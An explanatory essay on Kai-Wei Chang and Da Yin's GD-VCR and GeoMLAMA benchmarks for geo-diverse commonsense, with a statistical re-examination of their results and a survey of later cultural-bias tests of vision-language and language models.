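# Kai-Wei Chang on geo-diverse commonsense and cultural bias in AI models

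## What geo-diverse commonsense is and why Chang and Yin set out to test it

Geo-diverse commonsense is everyday knowledge that people in one region share and people elsewhere may not. In the standard example, American brides usually wear white, while brides in traditional Chinese weddings usually wear red. Kai-Wei Chang and Da Yin, computer scientists who worked together at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), built two early tests of whether AI models have this knowledge. GD-VCR (2021) consists of questions about film images, and GeoMLAMA (2022) uses fill-in-the-blank sentences in five languages.

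AI researchers usually define commonsense as knowledge that everyone shares, such as the fact that people breathe. In *Broaden the Vision*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that people share some of this knowledge only locally. In their example, a viewer who sees a woman in a bridal gown at a party concludes, without a caption, that this is a wedding and that she is probably the bride. But that conclusion depends on knowing what brides wear. In a traditional Chinese wedding, the bride often wears red and a red cloth covers her face, so a viewer or model familiar only with white gowns may not recognize the scene as a wedding.

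The idea covers more than weddings. In *GEOMLAMA*, Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gathered examples from habits, customs, regulations and geography that locals would know without looking them up, such as a country's staple food or the side of the car on which the driver sits. They required the thing itself to be familiar everywhere, so that only the answer may differ from place to place. That ruled out the names of festivals and presidents, which are rare words in some languages, because a model might fail to understand the word even if it had no trouble with the custom.

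### Chang, Yin and bias in AI

Chang is a professor of computer science at UCLA and co-director of its DataX AI Technology Center. UCLA DataX also lists Chang as an Amazon Scholar at Amazon AGI, the company's artificial general intelligence group. Yin was Chang's doctoral student, and they were still publishing together in 2025, according to UCLA's list of the research group's papers. Both worked on VisualBERT (2019), one of the first vision-language models, which take an image and text together. It was one of the two models they tested on GD-VCR, so they were partly criticizing their own work.

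Chang's public remarks about bias have mostly concerned gender. In a February 2023 interview for Amazon Science's *AAAI*, a report on that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Chang said that an image generator asked for a doctor will probably draw a man. Chang suggested that the user could add to the request that people of any gender and skin tone can do the job, or that the developer could train the model on more diverse data. In *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the slides for a talk, Chang sorted the possible harms into unfair portrayal of some groups, allocation of resources, and exposure to manipulation. Chang also urged researchers to admit the limits of their systems, study the harms, build data and tools for examining how models behave, and find ways to control them. GD-VCR and GeoMLAMA are examples of such data and tools.

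In both the doctor and the wedding dress examples, the request leaves out a detail and the model fills it in, most likely with whatever was common in its training data. Adding a line to the request helps if the model can already draw a female doctor and just tends not to, but not if the model has never learned what a bride wears in Chengdu.

### How models learn, and how researchers test them

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, models of this kind learn from a huge, general body of data, such as web text or captioned pictures, typically by predicting parts of it that are hidden from them. Fine-tuning then trains them further on one particular task, such as answering multiple-choice questions about film scenes. Researchers compare the results using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers.

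Probing tests a pre-trained model without fine-tuning it. The researcher gives the model a sentence with a gap, say one about the usual colour of the dress in traditional Chinese weddings, and checks whether it scores the right word highest among a list of candidates (red, white, black, blue and so on). Since the model has had no further training, its choice can only reflect what it learned in pre-training and the wording of the sentence, to which probes are notoriously sensitive.

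Yin and Chang fine-tuned the models in GD-VCR on questions about mostly Western films before testing them on scenes from elsewhere. If such a model does badly on questions about a Korean wedding, the cause may be pre-training, fine-tuning, or both. GeoMLAMA probes models without fine-tuning them, which rules out fine-tuning as a cause.

### What earlier work had found

The first warnings came from research on pictures. *No Classification without Representation*, by Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), examined where the photographs in ImageNet and Open Images came from. Many developers use these large, free sets of labelled pictures to train classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. The researchers could locate roughly 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. About 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe.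 In ImageNet, the American share was around 45%. China and India, then the two most populous countries, supplied about 1% and 2% of each collection.

Shankar's team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online of bridegrooms and other kinds of people from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. In a second comparison, a classifier trained on Open Images recognised American bridegrooms with high confidence but was far less consistent with those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Shankar and colleagues admit a weakness in their method, which is that they found the pictures through web search and, for the comparison between countries, filtered them with another image classifier. This process would have excluded pictures that no classifier could recognise, so the real difference may well be larger than the one they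 saw.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of ordinary household objects. Five of the systems were commercial services from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection taken in 264 homes across 54 countries. A system was counted as correct if any of its five best guesses was right. On average, the systems were about 15 percentage points more accurate on objects from American homes than on objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Several mistook a bar of soap in a Nepalese home for food.

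Part of the explanation is again where the training pictures come from. DeVries and colleagues add a second cause, language. The builders of most collections searched the web for pictures tagged with words from an English list. An Indian wedding looks very different from an American one, but a photograph of it tagged in Hindi will not turn up in an English search. When the team ran the same searches in English and Hindi on the photo site Flickr, the pictures were visibly different.

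All of this concerned recognition, or naming a thing correctly. It left open whether models also make mistakes when they have to infer from the red dress and the covered face that two people are getting married. Existing commonsense benchmarks could not settle this. Many relied on annotators from countries such as the United States and Britain, and Yin and colleagues point out that even two multilingual ones, XCOPA and X-CSR, consisted mostly of questions translated from English. A translated question keeps its original answer, so if an English question is based on the assumption that brides wear white, "white" is also marked correct in the Chinese version. Such a benchmark can measure how well a model handles Chinese without measuring whether it knows anything about China.

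Some researchers had already studied how commonsense varies by place. In 2020, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson used questionnaires to compare what people in the United States and India expect of occasions such as weddings and funerals. Chang and Yin turned differences of this kind into benchmarks that anyone could use to test a model.

### Three meanings of "favouring Western knowledge"

People who say that a model favours Western knowledge may mean different faults, and a model can have one of them without the others.

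Cultural bias may mean an accuracy gap, where a model is right more often about Western items than about non-Western ones. The gap is the first accuracy minus the second, in percentage points, so a model with 65% on Western questions and 50% on the rest has a gap of 15 points. Measuring it requires a benchmark with a correct answer for every region, such as GD-VCR. The difference in accuracy between American and Somali household objects is a gap of the same sort. Any such gap is evidence about the model only if the two sets of questions are about equally hard, which whoever builds the benchmark has to establish separately.

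Or they may mean the default answer, which a model gives when no country is named. If the sentence about wedding dresses names no country and a model fills the gap with "white", the model has a Western default. No answer is strictly wrong here, because the question does not say whose weddings it is about, so the test shows which culture the model favors rather than how accurate it is. Yin and colleagues ran this test in GeoMLAMA by deleting the country names from their probes. Chang's example of the male doctor is also a default answer, given as a picture.

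The third possibility is stance, or whether a generated text is written from the viewpoint of an insider or an outsider to the culture it describes. A model writing about a Chinese wedding for a magazine may get every fact right, including the red dress, and still present the dress as a curiosity that needs explaining, while describing an American wedding as something "we" do. Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions cannot detect this. The model has to write at some length, and a person or another model has to judge the result. Chang's group moved on to written text with SafeWorld in 2024 and later with InsideOut, which measures stance by having models write interviews with local people from ten cultures.

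It helps to keep these apart because a model can have one without the other. A model might fill the blank with "white" when no country is named and with "red" when the sentence mentions China. That model has a Western default but no accuracy gap, at least on this question. Another model might have no Western default and still misread many scenes from Asian films.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

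A test of geo-diverse commonsense has to divide the world's people into groups, and Chang and Yin divided them by geography. GD-VCR sorts its images into Western, East Asian, South Asian and African categories. GeoMLAMA covers five countries (the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya) and one language for each.

Region is only a rough proxy for culture, because people in one country differ by religion, class, age and language. Many brides in Chinese cities now wear white for at least part of the day, which is presumably why the probe specifies "traditional" weddings. Some apparent differences between countries may also be due to household income. DeVries and colleagues found recognition about 10 points worse in homes living on less than $50 a month than in homes with more than $3,500, and their results suggest that income has an effect of its own.

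A deeper version of the objection is that researchers do not agree on what they are measuring. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), by Muhammad Farid Adilazuarda and colleagues, surveys studies of culture in large language models, the text models behind today's chatbots. The survey covers 90 studies, according to *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024), an account of it by MBZUAI, Adilazuarda's university in Abu Dhabi. None of the studies explicitly defined "culture". Each dataset served as a working definition, and different groups used different datasets. Adilazuarda told MBZUAI that a model's grasp of culture "can't be simply represented as a number". The survey left out work on images, so it does not cover GD-VCR, but the criticism applies equally to GD-VCR.

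Chang and Yin had already conceded much of this. In the GD-VCR paper, Yin and colleagues write that limited resources led them to use regions as a proxy, and that groups within a region may differ in beliefs and behaviour. They note that Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Latin America are missing, and that most of the "African" images come from East Africa. They acknowledge similar limits in GeoMLAMA, which uses Hindi alone to represent India's many languages. Their resources were indeed limited. They report paying the GeoMLAMA annotators around $150 in total, at $12 an hour, and they did part of the annotation themselves.

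That explains the choice, but the problem remains, and better-funded researchers have it too. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) still describes definitions of culture in the field as inconsistent. It draws on a survey of 5,629 people who described in their own words what matters in their culture, which is a better starting point than a list drawn up by researchers. But the survey also sorts people by country, into thirteen groups.

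The shortcut weakens some claims more than others. Putting unlike groups under one label will more often blur a difference than create one, so a large gap between Western and non-Western items is hard to dismiss on this ground alone. A claim that a model leans towards one country is easier to doubt, because the answer can only be a country the researchers listed.

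## Evidence from questions about images: the GD-VCR benchmark

GD-VCR measures an accuracy gap. Its format comes from an older benchmark, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019. In VCR, a model gets a still from a film, a question about the people in it (such as why someone looks upset or what they will do next) and four possible answers, one of them right. VCR has 100,000 images and 264,000 questions, according to *Improving Vision-and-Language Reasoning via Spatial Relations Modeling* (2023). In a second part of VCR, which GD-VCR lacks, the model picks the best justification for its answer. Yin and Chang fine-tuned their models on VCR, whose films are mostly Western.

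### Construction

Yin and colleagues asked people from each region to take screenshots from films, television series, documentaries and trailers. Each screenshot had to show at least two people and something characteristic of the region. The researchers recommended events that happen everywhere but look different from place to place, such as weddings, funerals and festivals. The Western images came from the same YouTube channel of film clips as the images in VCR's development set (the part used to check models during training). These Western images serve as a control, because the models have already been trained on this kind of film.

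Other people who knew the region then wrote questions and correct answers in English. They used 17 templates, such as "Why is sb. here?", which the researchers had derived from VCR's own questions so that unfamiliar phrasing would not hurt the models' performance. The answers had to avoid local proper names and anything that only someone who had seen the whole film could know. The questions had to require inference. Asking what someone is wearing was too simple, but asking why a guest is so happy was acceptable, because the viewer has to infer from the clothes and faces that this is a wedding. Three people from the region checked each question and answer, and the researchers kept those that at least two approved.

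A program chose the three wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions in VCR's development set. It discarded any candidate that scored below 0.9 out of 1 for relevance to the question. It then selected the remaining candidate least similar in meaning to the right answer and to the wrong answers already chosen, heavily penalizing any similarity above 0.2. In Yin and colleagues' example, a still from an East Asian wedding, the right answer is that the woman is the man's wife. The wrong answers are that she is his mother, works in his family or is playing a game.

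The finished benchmark has 328 images and 886 questions. It is far too small to train a model on, and Yin and Chang intended it only for testing.

### The 2021 scores

| Region | Images | Questions | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | Text-only BERT | British and American people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 100 | 275 | 64.37% | 67.27% | 37.09% | 91.23% |
| South Asia | 87 | 221 | 54.90% | 63.57% | 33.48% | 92.98% |
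| Africa | 40 | 108 | 47.53% | 59.73% | 34.26% | 87.93% |
| East Asia | 101 | 282 | 45.51% | 50.18% | 35.46% | 83.05% |
| All | 328 | 886 | 53.95% | 59.99% | 35.33% | 88.84% |

Random guessing would score 25%. VisualBERT and ViLBERT both date from 2019 and are much smaller than today's models, so their scores are out of date. By 2023, the best model in *Improving Vision-and-Language Reasoning via Spatial Relations Modeling* had reached 83.0% on VCR's questions, compared with 70.8% for VisualBERT.

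Both models did best on Western stills and worst on East Asian ones. ViLBERT's gaps between Western and other regions were all smaller than VisualBERT's. Yin and colleagues suspect that pre-training is part of the reason, since ViLBERT learned from 3.3 million images and VisualBERT from about 80,000. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot separate the causes.

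### How much of the gap could be chance

Yin and colleagues averaged each score over three training runs, which reduces random variation from training but not from the choice of questions. They give no margins of error for the choice of questions. The margins below were calculated separately, using their question counts.

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For VisualBERT, this is 2.9 points on the 275 Western questions and 3.0 points on the 282 East Asian ones. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(2.9² + 3.0²), or roughly 4 points, and doubling it gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

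VisualBERT's East Asian gap is therefore 18.9 ± 8 points, and ViLBERT's is 17.1 ± 8. Chance is very unlikely to explain either. VisualBERT's African gap (16.8 ± 11) also exceeds its margin of error, and its South Asian gap (9.5 ± 9) barely does. ViLBERT's gaps for South Asia (3.7 ± 9) and Africa (7.5 ± 11) are smaller than their margins of error. Yin and colleagues describe both models as significantly worse on all three non-Western regions, but these results don't support that claim for ViLBERT on South Asia and Africa.

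If anything, the margins of error are too narrow. The formula treats every question as independent, but each still has 2.7 questions on average, and a model that misreads a still will probably get several of them wrong. Averaging over three runs also may not have removed all the random variation from training. The project's code page, *GD-VCR*, lists a score of 51.85% on the African questions for the single copy of VisualBERT that the researchers released, over 4 points above the average in the paper.

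### Whether the questions are equally hard

The text-only column in the table helps to check whether the East Asian questions are simply harder. BERT, a language model, saw the question and the four answers without the picture. Its scores differ by less than 4 points between regions, so the wording of the Western questions does not give away the answer much more than the wording of the others. The small gap also makes it less likely that the wrong answers, which all come from VCR, clash with the right answers much more in some regions than in others.

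BERT was not given the images, so its scores cannot show whether the pictures are equally hard to interpret. A crowded street is harder to make out than an office in any country. The African and Western parts also have modest differences that make the African questions harder for a model trained on VCR. The African questions and answers refer to 3.0 marked people or objects on average, compared with 2.3 for the Western ones. The African answers are also a little longer, and 7.3% of the vocabulary in the African part never appears in VCR's training questions, compared with 3.4% in the Western part.

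Yin and colleagues also gave 40 questions per region to crowd workers in Britain and the United States, who they assumed knew Western culture best. These workers scored 8.2 points lower on the East Asian questions than on the Western ones, and slightly higher on the South Asian ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that people apply their commonsense to unfamiliar settings better than models do. People did score far higher than the models, but with only 40 questions per region, the margin of error on their East Asian gap is about 15 points, too large to establish that the gap is narrower than the models'.

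Nobody ran the same test on local people. If East Asian viewers had scored 91% on the East Asian questions, those questions would be about as fair as the Western ones, and the Western workers' lower score would reflect what they didn't know. If East Asian viewers had also scored 83%, the questions would be harder or more ambiguous for everyone, and part of the models' gap would have nothing to do with culture. The three local checkers are no substitute for this test, because approving a proposed answer is easier than picking it out of four. The researchers also did part of the East Asian annotation themselves, which is a little awkward because that region accounts for most of the result.

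The African result is further limited by its sample of only 40 images. Most of them are from East Africa, so the result may not hold for Nigeria or Morocco.

### Where VisualBERT went wrong

Yin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in two ways, using only VisualBERT. First, they compared its scores across the keywords that the people choosing the stills had attached to them. On questions about stills with a groom, VisualBERT scored 69.14% for the West and 45.45% for the other regions. The gap was 12 points for weddings and 14 for brides, but only about 1 point for restaurants and students. On parties, the model did slightly better outside the West (56.25% against 55.83%). The researchers suggest that parties look much the same everywhere, with drinking and dancing, while weddings vary by region.

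This is what one would expect if unfamiliar customs were the problem, but the samples are small. A keyword needed only ten images in a region to qualify, which is perhaps 27 questions, and a score on 27 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points. The keywords "wedding", "bride" and "groom" also cover largely the same images. Some of the explanation came after the fact. Stills with customers had a gap of 22 points, nearly as large as the gap for grooms, and Yin and colleagues attributed the customer gap to street stalls in Asia and supermarkets in the West. They offer no reason for the 12-point gap on families.

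In their other analysis, Yin and colleagues tested whether models fail at recognizing what an image shows or at interpreting it. A model may fail on a Chinese wedding because it doesn't recognize the red dress, or because it recognizes the dress but doesn't connect it with weddings. The researchers wrote extra questions that required only recognition, for 30 images per region, and compared the scores with those on the ordinary questions about the same images.

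| Region | Recognition questions | Recognition score | Inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 22 | 65.15% | 66.60% |
| South Asia | 16 | 54.37% | 52.37% |
| East Asia | 26 | 58.74% | 50.47% |
| Africa | 22 | 56.06% | 40.35% |

The gap between the West and East Asia grows from 6 points on recognition to 16 on inference, and the gap between the West and Africa grows from 9 to 26. Yin and colleagues conclude that VisualBERT handles basic visual information fairly evenly across regions but fails when it has to reason about that information.

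The South Asian results do not fit this conclusion. The model was about as bad at recognising things in South Asian images as at drawing inferences from them, and the gap with Western images was already 11 points on the simple recognition questions. The samples are also tiny. A score based on 22 questions has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 6-point recognition gap for East Asia could reflect anything from a large Western advantage to a large East Asian one. The conclusion may be right, but 86 questions are too few to support it.

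### Giving a model cultural knowledge

If missing knowledge causes the gap, supplying that knowledge should narrow it. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023), at the University of British Columbia, tried this in *GD-COMET* and used GD-VCR to check the result. They started from COMET, a language model that takes a short description of an event and generates likely consequences or explanations. COMET had learned from North American crowd workers. For their version, they first trained the underlying language model on 770,000 statements about particular cultures that other researchers had extracted from the web, and then gave it COMET's usual training.

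To use GD-COMET on GD-VCR, the researchers had another program caption each still, then gave GD-COMET the caption's main phrases and the country's name. They fed the resulting inferences into VL-BERT, a vision-language model of the same generation as VisualBERT. For a picture of a girl in Somalia wearing henna, GD-COMET generated an inference about marriage.

VL-BERT alone averaged 58.63% on GD-VCR. It reached 59.59% with inferences from the ordinary COMET and 63.51% with those from GD-COMET. The improvement with GD-COMET looks real, since the worst of three runs with it beat the best of three without it by almost 4 points. But the gaps between the Western score and the others hardly changed. The East Asian score rose from 47.88% to 53.07% and the Western score from 65.27% to 69.93%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 17.4 points to 16.9. The gap between the Western and African scores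 shrank by 2 points and the gap between the Western and South Asian scores grew slightly, but both changes were well within the noise.

Bhatia and Shwartz present this as a success for cultural knowledge, and in overall accuracy it is. For the cause of the gap it is more awkward. The added inferences helped on Western films about as much as on East Asian ones. Either they did not contain the knowledge that the East Asian questions call for, or something else makes those questions hard. VL-BERT's own scores point the same way as the earlier ones, with a large East Asian gap and almost none for South Asia. (Yin and Chang later tried changing the pre-training itself, in a model called GIVL.)

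### Newer models and newer tests

In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) object that film scenes cover only part of everyday life, and that the difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong answers. Their benchmark, CulturalVQA, has 2,378 questions about web images from 11 countries, and the model has to write the answers instead of choosing them. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 67% and 72% on the two North American countries and between 43% and 56% on the African ones. This format also penalises missing vocabulary. Many correct answers are local words, such as *jebena* for an Ethiopian coffee pot, so a model can recognise the object and still fail because it cannot supply the name. Yin and Chang had deliberately kept such words out of GD-VCR.

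The gap persists in more recent tests, but its size varies widely. *GIMMICK* (2025), which covers 144 countries, found differences of up to 14.72 points in favour of Western Europe and North America. In *CultureVLM* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter open model from Meta scored 74.55% on Africa, 76.62% on Asia and 77.57% on Europe, which puts Asia and Europe less than one percentage point apart.

In *VideoNorms*, the closest successor to GD-VCR, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether a character in a 15-second television clip was following or breaking a social norm. The clips came from four American and four Chinese series. Seven open models did worse on the Chinese clips, but here too the items may differ in difficulty. Google's Gemini drafted the descriptions of the norms, and three local annotators corrected them. All three agreed on 54.0% of the American items but only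 14.2% of the Chinese ones. The researchers kept only items with strong agreement for the final benchmark, but people evidently found the Chinese material harder to agree on as well.

Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *ValueGround*, avoided the problem of unequal pictures by using the same images for all 13 countries. They turned questions from the World Values Survey into pairs of generated images, one for each of two opposite answers. Only the name of the country changed, and with it the correct choice. Six recent models averaged 68.8% on the United States, 68.3% on Germany and 68.2% on Britain, but 58.9% on India, 58.4% on Turkey and 58.1% on Mexico. Guessing would give 50%, so a gap of 10 points is large. Differences between pictures cannot explain the gap, because every country had the same ones. The answers might explain it, because where a country's average lies near the middle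 of the scale, the "correct" image is almost arbitrary. The test also concerns values, such as whether having children is a duty, rather than knowledge of customs, such as what a bride wears.

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of these tests. It comes partly from UCLA, and Nanyun Peng, who co-wrote GD-VCR, worked on it. It contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the two images in each pair differ in one culturally important detail. In Japan, for example, a plate with four fish on it is an offensive gift because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while a plate with three is harmless. The model must say whether the behaviour in each picture is meaningful, offensive or neutral in that country, and it gets credit only if both answers are right. Guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 21 models,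 scored 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. Scores were lowest for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They were higher for Western Europe, but also for Argentina and Brazil, so the results do not match a simple division into West and non-West. Local annotators checked every pair, although fewer than one picture in ten is a real photograph.

These tests also raise again the issue of whether models fail at recognising what an image shows or at understanding it, which Yin and Chang tried to settle with 86 questions. Recognition is a bigger part of the problem for current models than it appeared to be in 2021. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that several models can describe more than 70% of the cultural concepts in its test when asked in words, yet often fail to recognise them in pictures. Larger models were much better than smaller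 ones at describing the concepts, but the gain in recognition was much less.

Yerukola and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with written descriptions of the scenes instead of images. It succeeded on 45.3% of the pairs, double its score with images. The descriptions were the same texts the researchers had used to generate or find the images, so they may have drawn the model's attention to the detail that mattered.

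## Evidence from fill-in-the-blank sentences in five languages: the GeoMLAMA benchmark

GD-VCR found an accuracy gap in models that Yin and Chang had fine-tuned. GeoMLAMA probes models without fine-tuning them and also tests their default answers. Its most surprising conclusion is that the models have no built-in leaning towards American knowledge.

### Construction

Yin and colleagues recruited annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, who listed 16 everyday concepts that differ between the five countries, including traffic rules, units of measurement, date formats, the colour of stock prices, shower times, clothes drying, weddings and funerals. For each concept, the annotators wrote one or more English sentences with a gap for the answer and a slot for the country.

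Annotators who knew each country supplied the correct answers. The researchers then surveyed people about their own countries and kept the answers that a majority supported. They got 33 responses, an average of fewer than seven per country. For each sentence, the model chooses from a list of the correct answers for all five countries and some wrong answers of the same kind. The lists have 4.76 entries on average.

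Google's translation service translated the sentences into Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, and bilingual annotators corrected the translations. Each sentence also got four paraphrases, made by translating it into another language and back, so that the results would depend less on any one wording.

GeoMLAMA has 3,125 prompts, or 625 in each language. Each language has 125 prompts per country, but these come from only 25 sentence templates, each written in five wordings. Its results for Kenya, for example, rest on 25 questions with about 30 accepted answers in total, repeated in different wordings and languages. One accepted answer is worth more than three percentage points of a country's score in any one language.

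### Scoring

A language model splits long words into pieces. In the paper's example, "chopsticks" becomes "chop", "stic" and "ks". The model gives each piece a probability, given the sentence and the pieces before it. The score *l* is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

*l* = (1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(piece *i* | earlier pieces, sentence)

Here *L* is the number of pieces. Averaging keeps long words from losing simply because they are long. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a likelier answer. (For XGLM, a family of models that read from left to right, the average covers every piece of the completed sentence.)

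A model may still score "knives" higher than "chopsticks" just because "knives" is a more common word. To correct for this, the researchers score each answer again with the country removed from the sentence and subtract this second score, *l′*, from the first, *l*. The result, *s* = *l* − *l′*, measures how much naming the country raised the answer's score.

Suppose the sentence is about what people in China usually eat with. If the three pieces of "chopsticks" have log-probabilities of −5.1, −0.6 and −0.3 (invented numbers), their average is −2.0.

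| Answer | *l*, with "In China" | *l′*, with no country | *s* = *l* − *l′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| chopsticks | −2.0 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| knives | −1.6 | −1.8 | +0.2 |

On *l* alone, "knives" wins. After the subtraction "chopsticks" wins, because the mention of China made it much more likely and hardly affected "knives".

If a question has two accepted answers, the model's top two choices count. Iran's staple foods are rice and bread, so a model that ranks noodles and rice highest gets one out of two. A model's overall score is the share of all accepted answers that it found.

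### What the 11 models scored

Yin and colleagues tested 11 multilingual models from the mBERT, XLM, XLM-R, mT5 and XGLM families. Most of the average scores were between 30% and 40%, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so the models had learned only a little about these customs. Size made little difference, as the largest model beat the smallest by only 1.5 to 2.4 points within the three families that came in several sizes.

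Models seldom answered questions about a country best in that country's own language. They did so only for Iran. English worked best for questions about China and India, and Chinese and Persian tied for best on Kenya. For the United States, Persian worked best in all 11 models. Averaging the appendix scores gives 50% on the American questions in Persian and 30% in English. Because this advantage appears in five unrelated families of models, it may well come from something in the Persian sentences or answer lists, though the researchers do not look into this.

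### The claim of no American default

To find each model's default answers, the researchers removed the country's name from every sentence and compared the model's choices with each country's accepted answers. Most models' choices matched India's answers most often and matched America's poorly. The researchers therefore concluded that the models are "not intrinsically biased" towards the United States.

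Readers can't check this claim for mBERT, XLM and the two XLM-R models from the published numbers. For these models, the appendix table of scores without country names is identical to the table with country names in all 100 cells, so one of the two must be a copying error.

The scores for the other seven models, three from the mT5 family and four from XGLM, do differ. The averages below are a separate calculation that uses those appendix scores across all five languages. The chance levels are the average number of accepted answers divided by the average list length.

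| Country | Accepted answers per question | Chance | Country named | No country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.16 | 24.4% | 35.1% | 34.5% |
| China | 1.12 | 23.5% | 29.5% | 41.9% |
| India | 1.32 | 27.7% | 34.5% | 42.6% |
| Iran | 1.16 | 24.4% | 28.0% | 35.3% |
| Kenya | 1.25 | 26.3% | 30.6% | 40.9% |

India ranks first partly because it has a longer list of accepted answers, which makes it easier to match one by luck. When the sentences don't name a country, China scores highest relative to chance (18 points above it), followed by India (15). The United States is still last, at 10. The claim that these seven models do not default to American answers therefore holds after correcting for chance, although the American score is only 8 points below India's, equivalent to two or three answers.

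A low American score may also be partly due to American habits being unusual among these five countries. When no country is named, the researchers mark the model's one answer against five lists, so an answer that several countries share earns credit for all of them. The United States is the only one of the five that mostly uses feet and Fahrenheit, so a model that fills the blank with a metric unit earns credit for the other four.

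Oddly, the models did better without the country's name in about three-quarters of the 175 combinations of model, language and country. The most extreme case is XGLM-4.5B, which got 13.79% on Iran in Chinese when the sentence named Iran and 63.45% when it did not. Yin and colleagues do not explain how they scored the sentences without a country. The formula for *s* cannot apply, since *l* and *l′* would be identical and every answer would score zero. Presumably they used *l* alone.

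If so, the last two columns of the table measure different things, and comparing them shows a drawback of the subtraction, which removes credit for answers the model already rated as likely. If "rice" is already the model's top answer for a staple food, adding "In China" cannot raise its probability much, and some other food may gain more and rank first. Low scores with country names may therefore reflect the scoring method as well as gaps in the model's knowledge.

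When the prompts name a country, the United States has the highest average of the five countries. Without the Persian prompts, which produced the strange result, India's average is higher than that of the United States.

### Reporting bias

The researchers suggest that reporting bias explains the results. People tend not to write down what everyone around them already knows. Few Indians would mention in Hindi which side of a car the driver sits on, while a foreign visitor might. A model would then learn more of these everyday facts about India from text in other languages than from text in Hindi.

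This idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of Wikipedia word counts for one concept, staple food. In English Wikipedia, "rice" occurs with "staple food" 1,040 times and "bread" only 33 times, which might explain why models do not default to bread. The counts that include a country are tiny. "Rice", "staple food" and "China" occur together 25 times in English and 3 times in Chinese, while "bread", "staple food" and "the United States" do so 7 times in English and 3 times in Chinese.

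English Wikipedia is 7.6 times as large as Chinese Wikipedia, so 3 occurrences in Chinese are equivalent to about 23 in English. The American fact occurs 7 times in English, compared with an adjusted 23 in Chinese, as reporting bias predicts. The Chinese fact occurs 25 times in English, also compared with an adjusted 23 in Chinese, which is almost no difference. The comparison depends on only three Chinese sentences for each country. Also, XLM-R, mT5 and XGLM were trained mainly on web pages, where people may write about food differently than they do in an encyclopaedia.

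### Chat models and the language of the question

A plainer explanation for the language results is that the models were worse at some languages. The appendix on GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, supports this. Yin and colleagues turned the sentences into ordinary questions and let GPT-3 answer freely. It scored 41% in Chinese, 19% in Persian, 9% in Hindi and 0% in Swahili. The table gives its English average as 50.23%, but the five country scores in that row average 60.27%, which is also the figure needed to make the table's overall average correct. GPT-3 scored 66% on Kenya in English, so ignorance of Kenyan customs cannot explain its zero in Swahili.

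The United States came first in English with 69%, or 20 accepted answers out of 29, but Kenya was only one answer behind.

Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, put GeoMLAMA's questions to eight chat models. This time size did help. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 50% on both the American and Chinese questions, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 60% and 70%. When asked in English, GPT-4 did about as well on China (85%) and India (81%) as on the United States (81%), but much worse on Iran (44%) and Kenya (53%). Errors in the answer key could explain some of that gap, since few people had checked the Iranian and Kenyan answers. The marking was also lenient, since a model needed to mention only one accepted answer.

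English was again usually the best language. GPT-4 did better in Chinese than in English on questions about China (89% in Chinese), and better in Persian on Iran (51%), but worse in Hindi on India (70%) and in Swahili on Kenya (45%).

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. It extends an earlier benchmark of everyday questions, such as when people usually have dinner, to more than 30 pairs of language and place. Local people supplied the answers without using search engines or language models. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 59.5% on the short-answer questions for the newly added places. Its scores in English ranged from 85.2% for Singapore to 43.4% for Morocco. It scored 72% for Australia, but its scores for Ireland (60%) and Sweden (59%) were barely above its score for Egypt (58.2%) and below its score for the Philippines (61.2%),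 so the pattern does not look like a simple Western advantage.

GPT-4.1 answered in both English and at least one other local language for 14 places. It did better in the other language for eight of them, including France, Japan and Egypt, and better in English for Morocco, Ireland, the Basque Country, Ecuador, Sri Lanka and Singapore. Answers had to match exactly after some tidying of word forms, which penalizes languages whose words can be spelled several ways and may explain some of the low scores, such as 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic.

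In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge of a culture from command of its language. They gave about 80 models two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about local matters and one unrelated to any culture, and asked every question in English and in each of 13 other languages. They estimated each model's ability on a common scale, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty.

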